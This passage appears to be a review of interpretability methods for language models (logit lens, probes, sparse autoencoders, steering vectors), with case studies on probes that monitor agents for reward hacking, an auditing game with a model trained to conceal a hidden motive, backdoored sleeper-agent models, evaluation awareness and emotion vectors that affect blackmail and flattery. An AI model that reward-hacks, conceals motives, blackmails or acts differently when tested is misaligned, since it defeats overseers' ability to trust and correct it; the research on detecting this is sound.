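An earlier benchmark, *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024), includes the logit lens as a means of control. It treats the logit lens, the tuned lens, linear probes and sparse autoencoders as methods that each translate an activation into scores a person can interpret. If a method can also translate the scores back into an activation, researchers can change a score and see whether the output changes to match.

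The logit lens normally works in only one direction, so the researchers had to add the return step. To make a model mention coffee, they

1. multiplied the activation by the unembedding to get a score for every word piece,
2. raised the score for "coffee" to a multiple of the highest score, and
3. converted the edited scores back into an activation with a pseudoinverse, the closest available substitute for an inverse of the unembedding.

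For probes and contrastive steering vectors, they added the direction to the activation. They used ten simple topics, including coffee, chess, snow and San Francisco, and 210 open-ended prompts such as "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished". An intervention counted as a success if the topic's word appeared in the next 30 tokens. The models were GPT-2 small, Gemma2-2b, Llama2-7b and Llama3-8b.

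The two lenses generally had the highest success rates and needed smaller changes to the activation than the other methods. They succeeded about 50% to 60% of the time while keeping coherence within one point of normal. However, ReFT-r1 did better than the lenses on Gemma2-2b, the only model on which the researchers could test it. Prompting gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of the interventions.

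Bhalla and colleagues attribute the weakness of probes and steering vectors to irrelevant patterns in the training sentences. The probes scored 100% on held-out sentences, so their accuracy did not reveal the problem. The success measure probably contributed too, because it checks for one word and a lens intervention raises that word's score. A vector that made the model describe espresso and baristas without writing "coffee" would count as a failure.

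The lenses lost much of their advantage on the broader concepts tested, which were religious language, gendered language and answering in French. For religion, the researchers had to pick ten words to promote, including "Christ", "Allah" and "holy", and for French they found no way to use the logit lens. No intervention worked consistently across these concepts and models, and prompting was usually better.

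Some of these results have held up better than others. The advantage of lenses for single words fits Billa's later finding that the logit lens predicts which concepts a mean-difference vector can steer. Bhalla and colleagues blamed the autoencoders' low scores on noisy labels, but the scores also partly reflect how researchers chose features at the time. Prompting no longer beats every intervention, although the interventions that match it are more elaborate than any in this study.

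### Do autoencoder features make better probes?

A probe trained on autoencoder features might need fewer examples than one trained on raw activations. If one feature already represents the concept, training only has to identify that feature. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they kept the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic probe on them.

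The researchers picked whichever of five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, did best on validation data. They then added autoencoder probes to the options and checked whether the result on test data improved. This procedure was meant to keep a lucky pick among many autoencoder probes from deciding the comparison.

With plenty of balanced data, the autoencoder probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 datasets, but average test performance fell slightly. It also did not help with as few as two training examples, or when one class made up only 5% of the data. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, it did no better when the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels, and it often did worse when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts.

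A feature that detects the English phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French, because the feature was not active on the French phrase at all.

An earlier Anthropic study found a small advantage for autoencoder probes. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced this by taking each feature's highest activation over the whole text, which raised the share of datasets where the autoencoder probe won from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the researchers let those probes combine information from all the tokens too, the share fell to 8.7%.

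The results do not rule out gains from autoencoders in other settings. Tillman and Mossing recommended autoencoder features when labels are plentiful. Kantamneni and colleagues also cite a study in which a modified autoencoder probe did better on safety datasets, though only against ordinary probes that used a single token. Their own core results were similar on Llama-3.1-8B. The ordinary probe is the sensible first choice for someone who already has labels.

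### Finding concepts that nobody has labelled

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) mainly argues that someone who has to supply the labels can only look for concepts they have already thought of. It accepts that sparse autoencoders may be worse for detecting or steering a known concept, but claims they are especially useful for finding unknown ones, for instance when an auditor wants to know which unexpected properties of an application bias a model's decision.

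Two examples from Kantamneni and colleagues illustrate this. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, a single feature told the two apart with an AUROC of 0.82. The feature was mostly active on punctuation, and the researchers found that ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human ones more often ended in a space. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, another feature's classifications differed from many of the labels. Three language models, by majority vote, then classified 25% of a sample of 1,000 labels as wrong.

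The researchers later got the same insights from ordinary logistic probes by checking which texts the probes scored highest. They conclude that autoencoders were unnecessary here. That is true in principle, but they made the grammar discovery with the autoencoder and knew what to look for when they returned to probes. They also acknowledge that an ordinary probe gives a single broad direction, while an autoencoder can split a dataset into many features to inspect one by one.

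On the sentences with wrong labels, the single grammar feature was considerably more accurate than a logistic probe trained on those labels. This may be because the autoencoder learned the feature without the labels.

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary may not contain the concept of interest. Its features are useful for generating hypotheses, but a concept's absence from the dictionary is poor evidence that the model lacks it.

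### Choosing features that steer

Sparse autoencoder feature labels describe the texts that activate a feature, but steering depends on how the feature affects the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that features that activate on a concept seldom also promote it in the output. When they strongly amplified an early-layer feature in a Gemma 2 model that activates on the word "primary", the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". Amplifying a later-layer feature that promotes the word "hair" produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

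To find features of the second kind, they compute an output score. They apply the logit lens to the feature's decoder column and list the 20 tokens it promotes most. They then amplify the feature while running the model on the prompt "In my experience," and measure how likely the highest-ranked of those tokens becomes. This takes one forward pass per feature and no examples of the concept. Here a simple method, the logit lens, makes sparse autoencoders more useful.

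When Arad and colleagues tested steering on AxBench's concepts for Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with a high output score raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 (86%) at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 (21%) at layer 31. The filtered scores are about three times the 0.191 and 0.140 that AxBench reported, but the filter accounts for only part of that difference. The rerun scored higher than AxBench even without the filter, perhaps because of different test instructions or an inconsistent judge.

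Filtering also removes concepts, so the filtered scores average over only the features that passed, while prompting and the other methods are scored on all 500 concepts. *From Input to Output* (2026) accounts for this by measuring the score at every level of coverage, from a few of the best features to all of them. Its own filter, which considers both the texts that activate a feature and the feature's effect on the output, did 23.2% better than no filter and 30.5% better than the output score, which implies that the output score did about 6% worse than no filter. That test used layer 20 of the smaller Gemma model, so the output score's benefit may depend on the model.

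Jørgensen and Hansen instead replaced the feature labels with tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They ran Gemma-2-9B on the posts, matched features to tags by how well each feature predicted the tag, kept the 50 best matches for each site and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. On several sites the features steered about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, but overall they steered less well than prompting.

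The concepts for these features were easier than AxBench's. The matching step selects topics that the autoencoder represents well, and prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with the old. But on the concept rating alone, the gap between features and prompting mostly closed, which supports the view that bad labels had held autoencoders back. Dropping the output score from the selection made little difference.

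*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that the features with the highest statistical scores are often not the best for steering. Features that point in a similar direction to a linear probe for the behaviour tend to steer comparably well, so a probe can help find features that the usual ranking misses.

### Training the vector on preferences

A mean difference is an average, and nothing in its construction makes it good at steering. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, instead start with an arbitrary vector and adjust it by gradient descent. Their method, RePS, uses pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept ($y^c$) and one without it ($y$). With the vector switched on, it increases

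$$\frac{\beta}{|y^c|}\log p(y^c) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log p(y),$$

where $p$ is the steered model's probability for an answer and $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens. The factor $\beta$ gives more weight to the answer with the concept when the unsteered model finds it unlikely. RePS also trains for the opposite case. It removes any positive component along the vector from the activations and rewards the model for preferring the ordinary answer.

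At layer 20, the resulting vectors scored 0.606 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.892 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.178 and 0.322 for the mean difference. Most of this improvement comes from training the vector, since one trained only to make answers with the concept more likely reached 0.568 and 0.788.

Steering vectors trained with RePS narrow the gap to prompting, but prompting still usually scores higher. The RePS vector beat prompting at layer 10 of the 2B model (0.756 against 0.698) but scored lower on the newer Gemma-3-27B (1.269 against 1.547). On Gemma-3-27B, the single RePS vector did better than LoRA trained the same way (0.982), although LoRA has more parameters. Wu and colleagues suspect that a longer search for good LoRA settings might change this result.

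They also used the vectors to keep a concept out of the answers. In ordinary use, an instruction did this better, scoring 1.258 against 1.031 on Gemma-3-27B. The vectors did better when the user's message told the model to ignore the instruction. In a test with 20 rules about the form of the answer, prompting scored 0.275 on that model and the vector 0.734. The larger of the four models were more vulnerable to this attack, which the researchers attribute to larger models following instructions better, including the attacker's.

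A user can't argue with a steering vector in the same way, because it isn't part of the text. But the advantage depends on the attack. When the prompt instead contained many examples of broken rules, the vector did about as well as an instruction placed after the user's message, though the model is more likely to reveal an instruction placed there.

### Copying what a prompt does to the activations

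Like steering, an instruction in the prompt works by changing activations. To measure this change, Heyman and Vandeputte took an answer that a model had written under an instruction and ran the model on it with and without the instruction. The difference in activations was large at some tokens and almost zero at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token.

They therefore let the strength depend on the activation $h$ at each token:

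$$h' = h + \alpha\,\max(0,\,w^\top h + b)\,v.$$

The expression inside the brackets is a linear probe that determines how strongly to steer at each token, and $v$ determines the direction. $w$, $b$ and $v$ were trained to reproduce the activations that the instruction causes, either at one layer or at all layers together. The table compares steering scores on AxBench's layer-20 concepts.

| Method | Layers changed | 2B | 9B |
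|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | – | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Mean difference | one | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| RePS vector | one | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Imitation, same strength at every token | one | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Imitation, strength set for each token | one | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| Imitation, same strength at every token | all | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Imitation, strength set for each token | all | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The best version of steering beat prompting on both models, but on the smaller one the answers became noticeably less relevant to the question. Steering at every layer contributed more to the improvement than varying the strength between tokens, which made almost no difference at a single layer of the 9B model. Varying the strength mattered more for personality traits, where it raised the trait score by 9 to 25 points at a single layer, with coherence equal to prompting's.

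Instructions about format were harder to imitate. When the token-specific method steered all layers, models followed 61% to 72% of these instructions, depending on the model, compared with 62% to 86% for prompting. This version was trained on the wording of the answers, which worked better here than training it to copy activations. Some of the instructions contain a number, such as "Include two sections", and one vector for "include sections" can't specify how many, whereas a prompt can state any number without further training.

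Combining a steering vector with prompting worked better than either alone. Adding a single-layer vector to a prompted model raised the share of format instructions followed to between 83% and 93%, though coherence fell by up to six points.

Building these vectors takes more work than computing a mean difference, because each concept needs its own training run. The method also requires an instruction that already works, since the vector is trained to reproduce that instruction's effect. Someone who has such an instruction can keep it in the prompt instead, unless they have a reason not to.

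### When prompting is the wrong comparison

Prompting has an advantage in these benchmarks because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Models without that training may have no prompting baseline, which is why Bhalla and colleagues could not include prompting in their tests of GPT-2 small.

The best method for a particular use also depends on more than its score. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) compare prompting, fine-tuning and steering on eight criteria, including how easily one can undo the change. A developer can switch off a steering vector between answers, but full fine-tuning is hard to reverse and can damage unrelated abilities. They also rate steering with a mean difference as reliable and specific, which is too generous because such vectors push about a third of inputs the wrong way and change many behaviours besides the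 intended one.

Comparing steering with prompting makes the least sense when the goal is to understand the model. If a researcher believes that a feature represents baseball, asking the model to write about baseball will produce text about baseball whether or not the belief is correct. Amplifying the feature tests the belief, because if it is wrong, the model will usually write about something else. Jørgensen and Hansen make this argument for autoencoder features, and it applies equally to a mean difference or a probe's direction. They call steering "*controlled damage*" to the model. The damage makes steering less useful in a product, but it is still suitable for an experiment.

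Such an experiment needs different baselines, such as random directions of the same length and directions for related concepts, compared at equal side effects. If steering with the baseball direction produces text about baseball and steering with the others does not, the label describes the direction's effect at that strength. Hewitt's counterexamples show that the model may still represent baseball in some other way without steering.

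## Cases where a simple method was enough and cases where it was not

Outside benchmarks, a researcher usually has one question about one model, and a method is good enough if it answers that question. Researchers have used probes and mean differences to answer such questions about some of the most capable recent models. These methods have been much less useful when researchers could not name the concept in advance.

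### Monitoring agents for reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing what its designers wanted, for example by copying a remembered solution instead of fixing a bug. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect this from an agent's activations while the agent works.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested three of the most capable open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs. Goodfire's examples of reward hacking include copying answers, but also recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, so some of these runs may not have involved outright cheating.

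The obvious way to monitor an agent is to have a second language model read each transcript. Goodfire calls this slow and prohibitively expensive, and mentions that one Anthropic investigation covered 481 million transcripts. At 2,000 tokens each, an 8-billion-parameter monitor would need about five years to read them on one processor that sustains 100 trillion operations per second. A large developer could afford to use 1,800 such processors and finish in a day. But agent transcripts can run to millions of tokens, and a larger monitor would need even more computation. A linear probe that reads 4,096 coordinates per token would need 79 seconds on one such processor for the same transcripts, as long as it reads the activations while the agent is running.

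Goodfire found its direction by taking the mean difference on simple synthetic code examples. To check what the direction represents, the researchers searched internet text for the passages that activated it most. One described computer makers designing machines to do well on speed tests, and another described an image-translation network that hid information in an almost invisible signal. Neither passage looks like the synthetic examples, so the direction responds to something broader than a coding pattern.

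The resulting probes generalised well beyond their training data and caught cases that language models reading the agents' written reasoning had missed. This makes the probes a useful addition but doesn't show that they are better monitors, because the language models may catch cases that the probes miss.

The high rate of hacking also makes the threshold problem much easier. In the earlier example of a probe with 80% detection and 1% false positives, almost all alarms were false because true cases were rare. When half of all runs involve hacking, 98.8% of such a probe's alarms are correct. A developer could then act on an alarm by pausing the run or repairing a faulty task. If training made hacking rare, the same probe would need a much stricter threshold.

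An alternative that needs fewer resources is to ask the monitored model itself. *Say What You Know* (2026) compares this with probing on eight tasks for models that process images or video as well as text. The probe's AUROC was higher on all eight, by 0.04 to 0.13. It was 0.90 against 0.77 for detecting crimes in surveillance video, and 0.83 against 0.77 for hateful memes. Only the probes used labelled training examples, so part of the gain may come from learning each dataset's labelling rules.

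### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) used vectors for 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", to test whether emotion concepts affect what Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 does.

They had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, about 205,000 stories in all. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories, starting at the 50th token, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. This is a mean difference with the other emotions as the contrast. They then removed the main directions along which activations vary in neutral text. This made the readings less noisy from token to token, but the findings were qualitatively the same without it.

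Multiplying the vectors by the unembedding matrix gave sensible words; for example, the vector for "desperate" promoted "urgent" and "bankrupt". The readings also changed when only the dose changed in a message about taking Tylenol for back pain, so the vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary.

To look for an effect on behaviour, they listed 64 activities, asked the model which of two it would prefer for all 4,032 ordered pairs, and calculated an Elo score for each activity from the answers. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities with higher readings on the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (correlation 0.71), and those with higher readings on the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (−0.74).

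The researchers then steered half of the activities by adding a vector at the tokens that describe them. "Blissful" raised their scores by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that the model prefers an activity to one rated $\Delta$ points lower is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}.$$

An activity that had an even chance against some alternative would therefore win 77% of the time after the first change and 15% after the second.

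The researchers repeated this steering experiment with 35 emotions. The more strongly an emotion's readings had correlated with preference, the more steering with that emotion changed preference (correlation 0.85). They applied all 35 vectors at the same strength, so general disturbance from steering cannot explain why some raised the preference scores and others lowered them.

The push was large, half the average length of an activation across several middle layers, and a choice between two letters would not reveal damage to longer answers. Adding the "hostile" vector to the description of an activity might also change how the model interprets the activity rather than how much it favours it, a possibility Sofroniew and colleagues examine separately. Either way, the vector causally affects the choice.

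The paper also reports that emotion vectors influence how often the model blackmails, hacks rewards or flatters users, and stresses that this does not imply the model has feelings. Averaging and adding vectors was enough to answer the paper's question. Explaining how the later layers turn the vector into a choice would take a more detailed analysis of components.

### Neurons as detectors that need no labels

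In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried using the model's own neurons instead of labelled examples. A neuron's activation can work as a detector and its output as a steering vector, and neither requires training.

The difficult part is finding the right neuron among hundreds of thousands. Shone and Dunlap searched using the passages that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions of those passages, and the words the Jacobian lens associates with the neuron's output. They selected the neuron with either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search.

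The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with them worked about as well as steering with trained methods. Someone without labels can therefore get a usable detector from these neurons, but may soon be able to replace it, since Checkervarty's results suggest that a few dozen labelled examples can train a fairly good one for some concepts. The neurons seem more useful for steering, where *AxBench* and later work showed that matching a trained method otherwise requires training a vector for every concept.

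Neurons can also help show how fine-tuning has changed a model. Shone and Dunlap studied fine-tuned models in which researchers had deliberately planted backdoors (behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger) and other hidden traits. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

They then applied it to public models that had gone through "unlearning", which is meant to remove hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. The simplest test of unlearning is to ask questions about the topic, but a low score can't show whether the knowledge is gone or merely blocked. The neurons suggested that most of the unlearning methods tested had hidden the knowledge without removing it. The methods whose effect generalised seemed to work like a backdoor.

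An even simpler method can reveal what a model learned from fine-tuning on a narrow topic. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the activations of the original and fine-tuned models on the first few tokens of random text. Adding the difference to the activations makes the model write text that resembles the fine-tuning data. The method doesn't require guessing the topic first, but it does require access to the original model, and the strong traces come from narrow training.

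### Searching for a concept that nobody has named

Auditors often start with only a vague suspicion about a model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool for this situation that describes an activation in ordinary sentences. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

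1. The verbaliser receives one activation and writes a short description of it.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activation.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2},$$

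where $h$ is the activation, $\hat h$ the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0 and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. The trained autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The researchers first trained both models on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which kept the descriptions in normal English. To test whether the two models had still developed a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code.

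#### The auditing test

The test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its developers had trained it on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study of reward models, which score answers during training. According to the study, reward models give higher scores to answers with any of 52 features, such as chocolate in recipes. The developers then trained Haiku to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

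An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model. Noticing the chocolate did not count as a win. The agent had to establish that the model knew about these preferences as documented flaws in reward models. How much the new tool helped depended on what else the agent could use:

- With no access to the training data, agents with the autoencoder won 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Agents without it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.
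- With the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, plain text search did well and the autoencoder added nothing. Agents often searched for "reward model" and found the study almost at once.
- With all of the training data, the autoencoder raised the success rate. Agents here did worse than those with only the pretraining data, because they mostly searched the later training stages.

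Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any of these settings. They had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea connecting them.

A success rate of 12% to 15% is a real improvement on 3%, but an auditor would still fail in most attempts. The researchers trained the tool just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. A version trained two thirds of the way through mentioned some of the quirks but never mentioned reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The tool did not significantly increase the number of quirks that agents found, so it mainly helped agents connect them.

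#### A hypothesis to check by simpler means

The descriptions are often wrong in their details. According to one, the text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", but it did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes are more reliable than specific claims, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. They use the tool to suggest hypotheses, then check them by other means.

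This worked well when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. In one conversation, they did so before the user had mentioned vodka, the only plausible cue. The researchers therefore suspected a particular fault in the training data, and they later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They would have been unlikely to train a probe for "the user is secretly a Russian speaker" beforehand.

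They also used a mean difference to test the new tool. Its descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised an evaluation in 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. They built steering vectors from prompts that did or didn't state that a test was under way. On all six evaluations in this experiment, steering towards awareness raised the rate the tool measured, and steering away lowered it. They acknowledge that a linear probe might also detect unspoken awareness, though the probes in the section-sign experiment described earlier detected it poorly.

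#### What it costs

Training the tool for Gemma-3-27B took 576 processor-hours (a day and a half on 16 H100 processors) for the reinforcement learning alone. McKenzie and colleagues' probes took up to two hours on one processor.

The difference is larger when the tool is used. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which takes about 27 trillion operations with a 27-billion-parameter model. A linear probe on the same activation takes about 11,000 operations, so the tool needs about 2.5 billion times as much computation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. It makes sense to use the tool on a few puzzling transcripts and train a probe for whatever that reveals.

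### A known concept, good labels and a measurable outcome

The reward-hacking monitors and the emotion study shared three advantages: the researchers knew which concept they wanted before they started, could easily get clear examples of it, and had an outcome to count, such as a cheating run or a preference between two activities. In the auditing game, the outcome was measurable but the researchers were not told the concept, and the simple tools failed.

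Steering can fail when the concept is known but the available examples miss the mechanism, as with backdoors. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They built a direction from six questions that Anthropic had used in a probe for detecting models with backdoors, known as sleeper agents. Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones. A direction built from the actual trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model does not know the trigger.

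Multiple-choice benchmarks could miss the damage that steering did to the models' written answers, so a researcher who used only those benchmarks might have thought the steering was harmless.

A simple method can sometimes find a concept that nobody has named. For example, narrow fine-tuning leaves activation differences that reveal its topic. Finding them requires comparing two models, whereas the other successes relied on labels for the contrast. An auditor with neither labels nor an earlier model has nothing to subtract, so a more elaborate method is worth considering from the start.

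### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

These cases bear on a dispute about what interpretability research should try to achieve. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. They recommend choosing a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for a real safety problem, and first trying the simplest methods on it, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning. They recommend designing something more complex only after these have failed.

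In his 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda cited Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering had been more effective than complex methods. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes". According to Rob Wiblin, his interviewer, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of interpretability is probably dead.

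Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly at fully understanding a network's mechanisms and now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only text may miss more. The team still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

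Researchers who try simple methods first may still need more complex ones. The auditing game is a proxy task, and the most resource-intensive tool did best in its hardest setting. However, the approach depends on finding tasks that can be scored, and a method that does well when researchers have planted the answer might still fail on a problem nobody has anticipated.

One commenter on the post makes the related objection that nobody can say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton, for example, could hardly have predicted what mechanics would change. This is a fair point about a whole field, where some people should probably pursue long-term questions, but it is less useful to a team that has to decide whether a particular model is safe to release next month.

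The stronger argument for ambitious reverse engineering is that researchers who understood all of a model's mechanisms could in principle show that none of them produces the dangerous behaviour. Tests cannot guarantee this, because a model might behave well on every test and badly on an input that nobody tried. A probe's accuracy on its test cases likewise does not guarantee that it will work on other kinds of cases.

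Cammarata (2026) argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers gave up on neurons too early and can now understand most of them, even in models with trillions of parameters. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's loss, or average prediction error, by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons also distinguished passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

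The sparsity result came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, and in the Gemma 3 family that share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models needed more neurons for each token, with the largest Gemma 3 model using about twenty times as many as the smallest. Completely explaining a prediction therefore still takes more work in a larger model.

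A small rise in loss after removing the weak activations is a poor basis for a guarantee, because loss is an average over ordinary text. Suppose a backdoor affects one token in a million, and removing these activations raises the loss on that token by 10 nats. The average loss then rises by 0.00001 nats, which no one would notice. To rule out the backdoor, researchers would also have to explain the activations that matter only on very rare inputs.
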